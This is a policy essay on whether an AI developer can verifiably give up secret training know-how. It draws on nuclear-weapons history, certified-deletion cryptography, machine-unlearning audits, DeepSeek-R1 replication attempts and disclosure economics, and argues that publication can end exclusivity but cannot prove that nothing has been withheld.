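# Publication as a verifiable way to give up secret AI know-how

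## What is secret AI know-how, and what would giving it up mean?

The companies and states that lead in artificial intelligence (AI) owe part of their lead to unpublished methods of designing, training and running AI systems that make them better or cheaper than a competitor's. A leader may want a rival to believe that this advantage is gone, for instance because the rival might refuse limits on its own AI work while it suspects the leader of holding better methods in reserve. The leader can announce that it has abandoned a method or deleted every record of it, but the rival has no obvious way to check. Publication may solve this problem. If the leader releases all its methods to anyone who wants them, it no longer knows anything about building AI that the rival cannot also learn.

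This kind of mistrust already hinders agreements to slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American AI developers were converging in July on the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training runs in 2023, no lab paused because, according to Lawfare, none could be confident that the others would follow. States may likewise refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust other states to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Secret methods make compliance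 harder to check because better methods let the same chips do more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

### Methods, weights and chips

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to protect such know-how from theft. It uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems materially more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation, but excludes chips, data, finished models and common knowledge in the field. Secret know-how means the algorithmic insights that their holder has not published.

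Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. Pretraining insights improve a model before and during its main training run on very large amounts of data. One example is the transformer, a network design that relates all the words of a passage to one another at once instead of working through them in order, so that many chips can share the work. Post-training insights change a model after that run, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, developers fit a scoring model to those preferences, and further training pushes the original model toward answers that score well. Inference insights apply when the finished model is in use. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts the next stretch of text and the large model checks it, which speeds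 up the output. These examples are all public. The secrets that matter here are their unpublished counterparts, which nobody outside the companies can list.

The RAND team picked out properties of an insight to assess how hard it is to keep secret. The same properties are also relevant to how hard it is to give up.

Secret insights range in size from a few sentences of conversation to tens of thousands of lines of code. Even a small one can be important. Experts at RAND's workshop attested that an idea as consequential as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. Anyone who has understood an idea that small has all of it in memory. Secrets also differ in how many people need to know them. A small research team can keep some to itself, but many engineers have to know a method they apply every day, and giving it up would require each of them to forget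 it.

An insight is also rarely stored in only one place. In RAND's example, a training recipe exists as code, internal documentation and its developers' knowledge, so deleting the code would leave the documentation and the knowledge intact.

Secrets also differ in observability, meaning whether outsiders can detect a method from the way a system behaves. A model's outputs, speed and benchmark results can reveal part of its design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, as easy to notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no outward sign. Methods that competitors can spot presumably do not stay secret for long, so the secrets a leader still holds are more likely to be tricks that leave no outward sign. A rival watching from outside could not tell whether the leader had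 stopped using such a trick. Some secrets give an edge for only a few weeks and others for years, so a leader gives up very little by parting with one that is about to lose its value.

Unlike know-how, model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are a file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. A thief who takes the file can run the model immediately. Stealing a method doesn't provide a working model, but the thief can use it in every later model they build, given enough chips, data and skilled engineers. In RAND's example, an adversary that learned the core of RLHF before its inventors described it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

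Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, is also different because it consists of hardware in buildings. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* that governments could enforce a ban on large-scale AI research through declarations of compute and physical inspections, without examining anyone's algorithms. By RAND's figures, improved methods roughly triple what a given stock of chips can do each year, but inspectors can't physically measure methods as they can hardware.

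### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some know-how, called tacit knowledge, exists only in people. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing such knowledge inside organisations, applies the remark to the workplace, where tacit knowledge includes the reasons behind a design decision, the memory of what has already failed, and rules of thumb that a team follows but has never recorded. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes her definition from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two University of Edinburgh researchers who studied the design of nuclear weapons. They describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so that documents and computer files cannot effectively store it or pass it on.

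The "perhaps" in that definition matters because some tacit knowledge can be written down. Carrigan recounts that Iran's engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, but a significant number of the machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving minute traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance a machine turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. Nobody had told them to wear fabric gloves. That knowledge was tacit only in the sense that it was missing from what they had read, and it fits into one sentence. By contrast, Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain, and which no list of instructions will teach a child.

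Large projects involve both. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it had some of Europe's best physicists and Stalin's full backing, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Mackenzie and Spinardi attribute part of the delay to the effort of producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, and part to skills that the Soviet teams had to create afresh. It is harder to say how much AI know-how is tacit in either sense. Much of it ends up as code, which is highly explicit, but the finished code may not record which experiments failed or why the team chose that version.

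### Losing the capability or losing exclusivity

A party can give up an advantage by losing the capability behind it, as a state does when it scraps its missiles. Knowledge can be lost too, at least the tacit part. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented, and that anyone who wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them. But this loss would be slow, because it depends on people retiring and dying, and the physics textbooks would remain. No government could promise a rival that the tacit knowledge would be gone by a given date.

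A party can also give up an advantage while keeping the capability, by ceasing to be the only one that has it. It then loses exclusivity, which trade secret law treats as the loss that matters. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. It sued over a statute that let the agency disclose such data and use them in judging competitors' applications. Monsanto could still have used the data after disclosure, for example to develop new products, but the US Supreme Court called that irrelevant to the economic harm. The Court reasoned that the secret's value lay in the competitive advantage that came from "exclusive access to the data", and that disclosure would destroy this advantage. For data that Monsanto had submitted between 1972 and 1978 under an explicit guarantee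 of confidentiality, it held that disclosure without adequate compensation would be a taking of property. The case concerned property rights between a firm and a regulator, but the distinction between having information and having it exclusively also applies to rivalry between states.

Let *L* be the set of methods the leader knows and *R* the set the rival knows. The leader's exclusive know-how is everything in *L* that is not in *R*. Publication eliminates this exclusive know-how by adding it to *R* while leaving *L* unchanged, whereas destruction would eliminate it by removing it from *L*.

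So publication can only end the leader's exclusivity. The leader still has all its knowledge and can build everything it could before. A rival that worries about falling behind can benefit from this, but one that worries about what the leader might build gets no reassurance. Publication here means release to anyone, not just to chosen recipients. A private handover would end the leader's exclusivity toward the rival just as well, without giving the methods to everyone else.

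### The argument in premises

The case for publication draws on security research, trade-secret law and AI policy, and seems to have no single author.

1. People can copy secret know-how without leaving a trace.
2. A leader therefore cannot show that it no longer has the know-how.
3. Publication is an event that anyone can observe.
4. The advantage that a secret gives lies in exclusivity.
5. By publishing, a leader therefore ends its advantage in a way that others can check.

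The claim about copying rests mainly on the RAND work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company with no internal barriers, where an employee pastes a complete training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of colleagues can read. The researcher who asked for it downloads the document to her laptop, and nobody can determine afterwards how many copies exist. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* adds that algorithmic progress is "often memorizable", so a person could keep a copy without a file. The conclusion that a leader cannot prove it lacks know-how is an inference from these observations. The RAND team does not draw it, because their subject is theft, and a company guarding against theft has no reason to prove its own ignorance.

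The closest published argument to the claim that anyone can observe publication is in a forum post, *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race*, about a deal in which American and Chinese labs would open their internal models to each other. The United States would only have to verify that any model available to researchers inside a Chinese lab was also available to American labs, which the post describes as substantially easier than verifying other kinds of international cooperation. The deal covers access to models, not the release of methods, so it supports the claim by analogy at most.

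The link between advantage and exclusivity has the most direct support, from the reasoning in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* and from the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project considers algorithmic advantages over competitors to be AI companies' "main moat", and says the moat "evaporates" once everyone shares all algorithms.

The conclusion applies only to the advantage that comes from methods. A leader that published all its methods would still have its chips, weights and staff. Each premise needs its own test, starting with the claim that a leader cannot prove it no longer has knowledge it once had.

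## Why can no one prove that knowledge has been destroyed?

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, study a small, exact version of this problem in cryptography. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message and later wants him to prove that he has deleted it, so that he could not read it even if he got the key. If the message were a paper in a locked safe, Bob could return the safe, and Alice would know that he had given up any chance of reading the paper. But with an encrypted file, Bob can keep a copy, which he could read just as well as the original if he got the key.

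No procedure can prove that Bob has destroyed every copy of a file if the file consists of ordinary data, which cryptographers call classical. Suppose that a procedure destroys a file and produces a certificate. An honest Bob would run it on his only copy and send Alice the certificate. A dishonest Bob could copy the file first, run the procedure on one copy and send Alice the same certificate. Whatever test Alice applies, she is equally likely to accept the certificate in either case. Even if she watched Bob wipe his disk, she would also need to know about every other disk he had ever connected to it.

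The same limit applies to data-deletion laws. The European Union and California require companies to delete personal data on request, but Bartusek and Khurana point out in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) that cryptography cannot enforce these rules against a company willing to cheat.

### What quantum encoding changes

Broadbent and Islam show that Bob can prove deletion if Alice puts part of the message's encryption into qubits, the smallest units of quantum information. A qubit can carry one bit in either of two encodings, called the computational basis and the Hadamard basis. Measuring the qubit in the basis Alice used recovers the bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the bit. Nobody can copy the qubit first and try both, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

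The scheme works as follows.

1. Alice draws a long string of random bits and writes each one onto its own qubit, choosing between the two bases at random. She keeps the list of bases secret.
2. She takes the bits that she wrote in the computational basis, computes a shorter string from them and uses it, with a further random string, to mask her message. Bob receives the qubits and the masked message.
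3. If Alice wants Bob to read the message, she sends him the key, which includes the list of bases.
4. If she wants him to delete it, he measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis and sends her the results. She checks them against her own record at the positions where she used the Hadamard basis.

Bob doesn't know which positions Alice will check, so to pass he has to measure practically everything in the Hadamard basis. This scrambles the bits he would need to unmask the message. If he measures everything in the computational basis instead to save those bits, he has a 50% chance of matching Alice at each position she checks. With 20 such positions, he passes about once in a million attempts.

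Bob could try something subtler, so the proof relies on a general inequality. Leaving out a small error term, it reads

H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n

where *n* is the number of qubits. The first term measures how hard it is to guess the computational-basis bits, *X*, from whatever quantum information, *E*, a cheater has kept. The second measures how much the reported results, *Z′*, leave unknown about the Hadamard-basis bits, *Z*. If Bob's report is nearly perfect, the second term is close to zero, so the first has to be close to *n*, and he knows almost nothing about the bits that mask the message. Bartusek and Khurana extend this kind of guarantee to many other types of encryption. In their schemes, once Bob has produced a valid certificate, even unlimited computing power would not recover the message.

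A leading AI developer could not use any of this to give up what it knows. Its methods are already in ordinary files, and encoding them in qubits now would not remove those files. The scheme also depends on timing. As Broadbent and Islam note, if Bob had the key while he still held the qubits, he could read the message without disturbing them and then produce a valid certificate. Dey and Safavi-Naini (2026), in *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model*, say that Bob can either delete the message or decrypt it, but not both. A valid certificate is therefore evidence that Bob never read the message, whereas a lab that has trained models with a method has already read it. A lab that invented the method is in the position of Alice, who wrote the message and would still know it after Bob deleted it.

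Certified deletion might still help with secrets that a party handles without seeing. Bartusek and Khurana describe a server that computes on a client's encrypted data and later proves that it has deleted them, provided that it behaved honestly during the computation. A government could perhaps lend a method to a foreign data centre this way. But that would protect the government's secret from the data centre, whereas a leader that wants to reassure a rival has to prove that it has given up a secret of its own.

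### Proofs of ignorance

In *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding*, Deshpande and Kalai (2018) ask whether anyone can prove a lack of knowledge. They call the question paradoxical, presumably because someone who knows something can usually behave just like someone who doesn't.

Their answer is yes, in a particular setting. The prover generates a new problem at random, rather than starting from an existing one, together with a proof that she does not know its solution. The construction covers certain problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. A typical instance must be hard, and there must be a way to turn any instance into a random one, so that someone who could solve random instances could solve all of them.

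The discrete logarithm, a standard problem from cryptography, illustrates the idea. A fixed base is raised to some power and the result is divided by a large prime. The problem is to find the power given only the remainder, which is believed to be infeasible on ordinary computers when the numbers are large enough. Someone who creates such a problem by choosing the power and computing the remainder knows the solution, while someone who picks the remainder directly doesn't know the power and can't work it out. A proof of ignorance would have to rule out that she chose the power first.

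This kind of ignorance comes from how the problem was created, and it lasts because the problem is hard to solve. A lab that wants to prove it has forgotten a training method can rely on neither. Its problem, how to train a better model with the same chips, existed before the lab solved it. The copying argument therefore applies again, because a lab that still has the answer can take every step an ignorant lab would take without using what it knows. Nothing keeps the lab ignorant later, either. AI methods are hard to find, but not in the cryptographer's sense, since researchers find them all the time.

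Deshpande and Kalai wanted a building block for a protocol in which one party convinces another that a problem has a solution without revealing the solution. They did not have disarmament in mind, but their work is about as close as cryptography comes to what the leader needs. It certifies that a party never knew something, not that the party has stopped knowing it.

### What people remember

Even if a lab erased every file, its researchers would remember at least part of the contents. Britain's atomic bomb project shows how much a team can remember. More than twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, during the war. When the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, their written records stayed behind. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996, in a chapter written with Graham Spinardi), former members of the mission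 helped to compile a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle very clearly. The most helpful of them was Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy. He had an outstanding memory, but unlike his colleagues he had also secretly taken written material out of the laboratory, and from the outside he looked like someone who simply remembered a lot.

Destroying papers can also fail in more ordinary ways. When Moscow withdrew its experts from China in 1960, two weapons designers left behind shredded documents about implosion, the inward-directed explosion that sets off a plutonium bomb. The Chinese could still read the shreds and found them useful.

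A team's memories can be valuable without being detailed. Finding out whether an approach works at all often takes the most work, yet the answer can be remembered in one sentence. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how other countries learned from each successful bomb project how hard the task was. The Soviet Union ran only a modest research effort until the American bombs of 1945 showed that the task was possible, and then gave the project top priority. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. It was also publicly known that both uranium and plutonium would work as bomb material, so later programmes could concentrate on one instead of pursuing both.

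These outsiders knew only that someone else had succeeded. A team that had deleted its own work would also remember roughly what the method was, which variants had failed and which warning signs to ignore, so it could skip most of the experiments it needed the first time. Rebuilding would presumably be fastest for small insights that take a few sentences to explain, and slower for a large system with thousands of details that nobody remembers.

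A rival can't prove that researchers have forgotten something by testing them, because they can fail on purpose. The rival might question them, or give them a training task and see whether they still do better than outsiders. But a researcher who remembers everything can train a mediocre model and say that it is her best work. Such a test can only catch a leader that claims to have forgotten and then does suspiciously well.

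### Whether an AI model can verifiably forget

Some know-how may also be stored in AI models, since a model that a lab has trained on its own code and internal papers might be able to reproduce methods from them. Verifying that know-how has been erased looks easier for a model than for a person, because an inspector can examine the model's internals and run it as often as she likes.

The field of machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Its main motive is privacy, since deleting a person's record from a database does not remove what a model has learned from it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of how to verify unlearning, distinguishes between a data owner who requests the removal, a provider who changes the model, and an auditor who judges whether the new model still retains the information.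 *SMS* (2025) expresses the auditor's task as a formula. Let *M* be the original model, *D* the data to forget and *U* the unlearning procedure. A good verification method *V* should detect the data before unlearning, so that *V*(*M*, *D*) = 1, but not afterwards, so that *V*(*U*(*M*), *D*) = 0.

The obvious way to build *V* is to query the model and examine its answers. An auditor might check whether the model has become less accurate on the forgotten data, or is still more confident about that data than about data it was never trained on. *Efficient Machine Unlearning by Model Splitting and Core Sample Selection* (2025) called such verification fragile, citing the limits of tests that try to infer whether a given record was in the training data and the lack of robust alternatives.

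Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show that a provider can easily fool these tests. They worked mainly with image classifiers, including one that recognises faces. To fake forgetting a whole class of images, their attack retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an image into a classification, so that the model gave confused answers about that class. To fake forgetting particular images, the attack left the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. The filter recognised those images and returned answers that the model had given for similar images outside its training data. The verifiers accepted these fakes about 97% of the time for classes and 98% for individual images, although the model's learned representations were still intact.

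Their own verifier runs the original model and the supposedly unlearned one on the same images and compares their intermediate layers: which units become active, how far the internal representation moves, whether its nearest neighbours change, and how well it still fits among images of its kind. Because any retraining shifts a model a little, the verifier makes the same comparison for images the model was supposed to remember. It accepts the unlearning only if at least two of the four measures show a change specific to the forgotten images. It correctly judged 98.9% of class requests and 94.9% of individual-image requests, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

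This method may give a regulator most of what it needs for the privacy problem. It is not enough for a leader and its rival, even if it carries over from image classifiers to the much larger models that write code. Zhou and colleagues assume that the auditor has both the original model and the list of data to forget. Here the list would be the secret know-how, so the leader would have to give the rival's auditor exactly what it says it is destroying. A zero-knowledge proof might avoid this, because it lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a zero-knowledge framework for unlearning.

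Neither approach deals with copies. The internal check examines the model that the provider submits, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the provider actually deploys that model. A zero-knowledge proof can likewise show that someone ran a computation correctly on a particular model. But the original model is a file, so Alice's difficulty with Bob's file applies here too. The leader can unlearn one copy in front of the auditor and keep another unaltered.

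### Can know-how die out?

This argument about proof may treat knowledge as too permanent, since skills do disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi make the most developed case for this, arguing that nuclear weapons could be uninvented if their designers stopped work and trained no successors. They suggest that a break of perhaps two generations might be enough.

Part of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. By the spring of 1943, the physicists had essentially worked out the idea of the bomb and expected the rest to be straightforward. By their account, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the job would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

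They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but they said the programs did not replace judgement. A prediction within 25% of the actual yield counted as pretty good. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

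The remaining evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a bomb. MacKenzie quotes an American official's comment that a cookbook doesn't guarantee a good cake on the first try. Britain had its veterans and their manual but needed five years, longer than the original project had taken. The first plans for its atomic research establishment called for fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to master the implosion system.

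MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their argument. Many of their interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress how much depended on experience that only testing could provide. Most countries also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. They also list reasons why reinvention would be easier than invention. People would know that the bomb was possible, and engineers could bring relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional explosives. There might also be a simpler route to a crude weapon than any government has tried. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that someone with stolen plutonium could build a bomb from commercially available parts, although he later put his name to a more cautious assessment.

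According to Nautilus, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore recruited three young physicists in the 1960s who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded. This is evidence against the strongest reading of the uninvention thesis, because the physicists had no contact with anyone who held the tacit knowledge. But they produced only a design on paper, and much of what MacKenzie and Spinardi describe concerns casting, machining and assembling an actual weapon.

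Later writers on disarmament mostly fall between the two positions. The writer Jonathan Schell held that knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons cannot be erased from the world. In a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, the policy analyst Christopher Ford answers that a country may still find it very hard to relearn weapons design after a long absence. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as a spectrum. It starts with a state that takes its warheads apart but keeps the components. Near the other end is a state that has also given up its factories, its expertise and its belief that the weapons are worth having. As a state moves along the spectrum, its tacit knowledge erodes and rebuilding gets slower and more expensive. But Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility, because a state that makes rearmament a national priority,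 whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed.

MacKenzie and Spinardi seem to be right that knowledge can be lost, and a leader in AI could lose some of its know-how by disbanding its teams and waiting. I expect this to work less well for AI than for bombs, if it works at all.

Know-how that exists as code does not fade when people stop practising. The researchers would also keep related skills fresh while they built any kind of AI, much as engineers in civilian nuclear power keep skills that a bomb project could use. But a bomb project also needs uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that inspectors might spot before the lost skills return. The nearest equivalent in AI is monitoring compute, which checks whether know-how is being used, not whether anyone has it.

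Slow loss is also hard to certify, because even the people who are losing a skill may not notice. The United States stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled that trust in the computer programs grew during the pause, especially as some senior staff left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated the effect of a component's ageing on many of their weapons. In 1993, with another long pause in prospect, 22 leading current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future. One worried that plenty of people would be willing to vouch for weapons that nobody had tested.

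The designers could find out what they still knew only by trying to use it, and a rival would have to rely on the same kind of trial. Success would show that the leader's team still has the knowledge, whereas failure could mean that the team has forgotten or is pretending. Forgetting becomes more likely over decades, but an outsider could never certify that the knowledge is gone.

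## What does publication prove, and what can still be withheld?

A rival can check a publication without visiting the leader or relying on an inspector. It can download the papers and code and confirm that other people received the same files. Their dated copies show when the release happened and would reveal any later changes to the contents. The leader can't take the release back because copies might exist anywhere, which is also why it can't prove it has deleted a file.

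None of this shows that the published method works. The rival can test that by attempting a replication, which means following the published instructions and seeing whether they produce the claimed result.

### Attempts to copy DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek set off many such attempts in January 2025, when it released the weights of a reasoning model called R1 and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The central method is a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward, *r*, for reaching the correct result in the required format. Each answer then gets a score, *A*, relative to its group:

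A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. A setting called the clip ratio limits how much a single update can change the model, and a separate penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

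Outsiders could understand the idea from this description but could not simply repeat the work. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a May 2025 survey of replication attempts, Zhang, Deng and colleagues noted that DeepSeek had not released its training data or the configurations of its training stages.

Some groups reproduced the smaller models that DeepSeek had released alongside R1. DeepSeek had made these by distillation, in which a large model writes out solutions to many problems and a smaller model learns to imitate them. The company kept its 800,000 examples private, but anyone could use R1 to write new ones. The AM project collected 1.4 million examples. Another project, Light-R1, started with a million maths problems, trained on roughly 76,000 hard ones and then on about 3,000 even harder ones. Both projects used versions of Qwen2.5-32B, the same open model DeepSeek had used. Zhang and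 colleagues list the two projects' AIME scores as 72.7% and 73.0%, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's own distilled model.

These copies were as good as the original, but they are weak evidence that DeepSeek described R1's training accurately. R1 was the teacher model, so the copies would have turned out just as well if that description had been wrong.

Repeating the reinforcement learning was harder, because groups had to work from the description. A team with members at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* (2025) that researchers were still struggling to reproduce such results because DeepSeek and OpenAI had concealed key technical details. Using four techniques of its own, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B to score 50 points on AIME 2024. It beat the model DeepSeek had trained from the same starting point with reinforcement learning alone, and used half as many training steps. The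 most comprehensive effort may be Open-R1, from the AI company Hugging Face. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), it aims to rebuild DeepSeek's whole pipeline in public, including the distillation, the pure reinforcement learning and the full multi-stage training.

The DAPO result supports DeepSeek's central claim that reinforcement learning alone can produce strong mathematical reasoning. But the DAPO team relied partly on its own techniques, so its success doesn't show whether DeepSeek used similar ones and left them out of its paper or managed without them.

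### Partial, misleading and late recipes

Even a small missing detail can matter. A later version of DeepSeek's paper, available by January 2026, contains many of the settings that the replicators had lacked. One is the clip ratio, which DeepSeek set to 10 in the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning and which it says "plays a crucial role in training". Setting it too low excludes much of the model's output from the update and makes the model worse, while setting it too high may make training unstable.

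DeepSeek also compared GRPO with an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on a set of maths problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings was 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but almost as well when that setting was 1.0.

A leader could exploit this sensitivity to keep a method to itself, by publishing everything except one number or by giving a plausible wrong value. Anyone who followed the recipe would get a mediocre model and might conclude that the method had never been very good. If a rival suspected a trick, a failed replication would not prove it. The leader could reply that the rival's engineers had made a mistake, and this might be true, since even honest instructions can omit something important, like the gloves that Iran's centrifuge technicians needed.

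Replication is also expensive at full scale. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or more than five million answers. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and the model's performance jumped. A rival that stopped after 2,000 steps to save money could not check whether the instructions for the later steps were correct.

A successful replication shows that the published recipe is enough to produce the claimed result, but not that the leader still uses that recipe. A leader could publish a genuine method that it had already replaced with a better one, and every replication would still succeed.

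The leader could also publish the right method late. By the time DeepSeek's missing settings appeared, the DAPO team had already released a working system with its code and data, so the settings were probably less useful to competitors than they would have been in January 2025. DeepSeek had no obligation to publish anything and may have had ordinary reasons for the delay, but a leader that had promised openness could delay on purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given result has historically halved about every eight months. At that pace, a leader that released every method eight months late would need about half as much compute as its competitors for the same result, provided that nobody else found the methods in the meantime.

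### Secrets that nobody has named

If the leader publishes a complete, accurate and current recipe, the rival knows that this method is no longer exclusive, but it doesn't know whether the leader has other secret methods.

As before, *L* is the set of the leader's methods and *R* is the set of the rival's. Let *P* be the set of methods the leader has published. The leader's remaining exclusive know-how is everything in *L* that is in neither *R* nor *P*. The rival knows *R* and can read *P*, but to confirm that nothing remains, it would also need a full list of *L*, which only the leader has. A leader that has kept one method back can release the same files and sign the same declaration as a leader that has published everything.

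Verifying that a publication is complete is therefore as hard as verifying that secret know-how has been destroyed. In both cases the rival wants proof that something does not exist, either a hidden method or a hidden copy. An agreement can require that nothing relevant be withheld, as the 1946 American report on atomic energy did, but that doesn't give anyone a way to check.

Publishing a method still achieves more than claiming to have deleted it. Publication permanently ends the leader's exclusive knowledge of that method, while a claim of deletion leaves the rival as suspicious as before. If the rival notices that the leader's models do something it can't explain, it can also request the method responsible and test the answer. But this doesn't help with a training trick that leaves no outward sign.

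The rival could detect such a trick by checking whether the leader's models perform better than their compute would suggest, but only if the trick had a very large effect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that one company's models can differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turn compute into benchmark scores, so a trick that doubled efficiency would not stand out from the ordinary variation.

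Even a complete disclosure can be out of date by the next morning, because the leader's researchers might find something new, possibly by building on a half-finished experiment that nobody thought to include. If the leader alone kept up the historical pace of improvement, it would again be about 9% more efficient than others after a month, and twice as efficient after eight. A single release therefore loses its value as reassurance unless the leader stops its research or keeps publishing.

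### What silence tells the rival

The rival might learn something from the leader's silence after a publication. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, usually with a seller who knows more than the buyer about a product's quality. An unpublished method is like a defect in the product, because the leader would like the rival to believe there isn't one.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or be vague, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three. If he says that there are at least six, buyers should assume exactly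 six, because with seven he would have said seven. Since buyers should always assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, the seller might as well reveal the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version. His salesman holds a set of data, *x*, about a product of unknown quality, *θ*. He can report all of it, part of it or nothing, but the report, *r*(*x*), must be true. Since he can always reveal everything, he will only choose a vaguer report if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality:

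E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x

A rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the two sides of this inequality have the same average over all possible data. Since the left side is never lower, the two sides must be equal in practically every case. The salesman therefore gains nothing by withholding information.

These results do not carry over to AI, because they assume the buyer knows more about the seller than a rival knows about a leader. If they did carry over, the rival would only need to wait, since a leader with a second secret would know that silence revealed the secret's existence and would have no reason to keep quiet. Milgrom pointed out that his model lets the buyer verify statements such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying a salesman who holds an unknown number of facts, but did not pursue the idea. A rival that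 could verify such a statement from the leader would not need these results to know whether the leader had disclosed everything.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price. The explanation that later work took up is that investors don't know whether the manager has any news. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, describes how this undermines the earlier result. Some sellers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so buyers who assumed the worst about every silent seller would be wrong on average. Buyers therefore have to give silent sellers some benefit of the doubt, which lets sellers with bad news hide among those with nothing to disclose.

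Grossman's apple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that half of all sellers have never counted theirs. An uncounted box contains 50 apples on average. If every seller who had counted fewer than 41 stayed silent, those sellers' boxes would contain about 20 on average. Across both groups, a silent seller's box would contain about 41 on average, so buyers would pay for 41. Sellers who had counted fewer would therefore prefer to stay silent while those who had counted more would speak up, and buyers could no longer conclude that a silent seller's box was empty.

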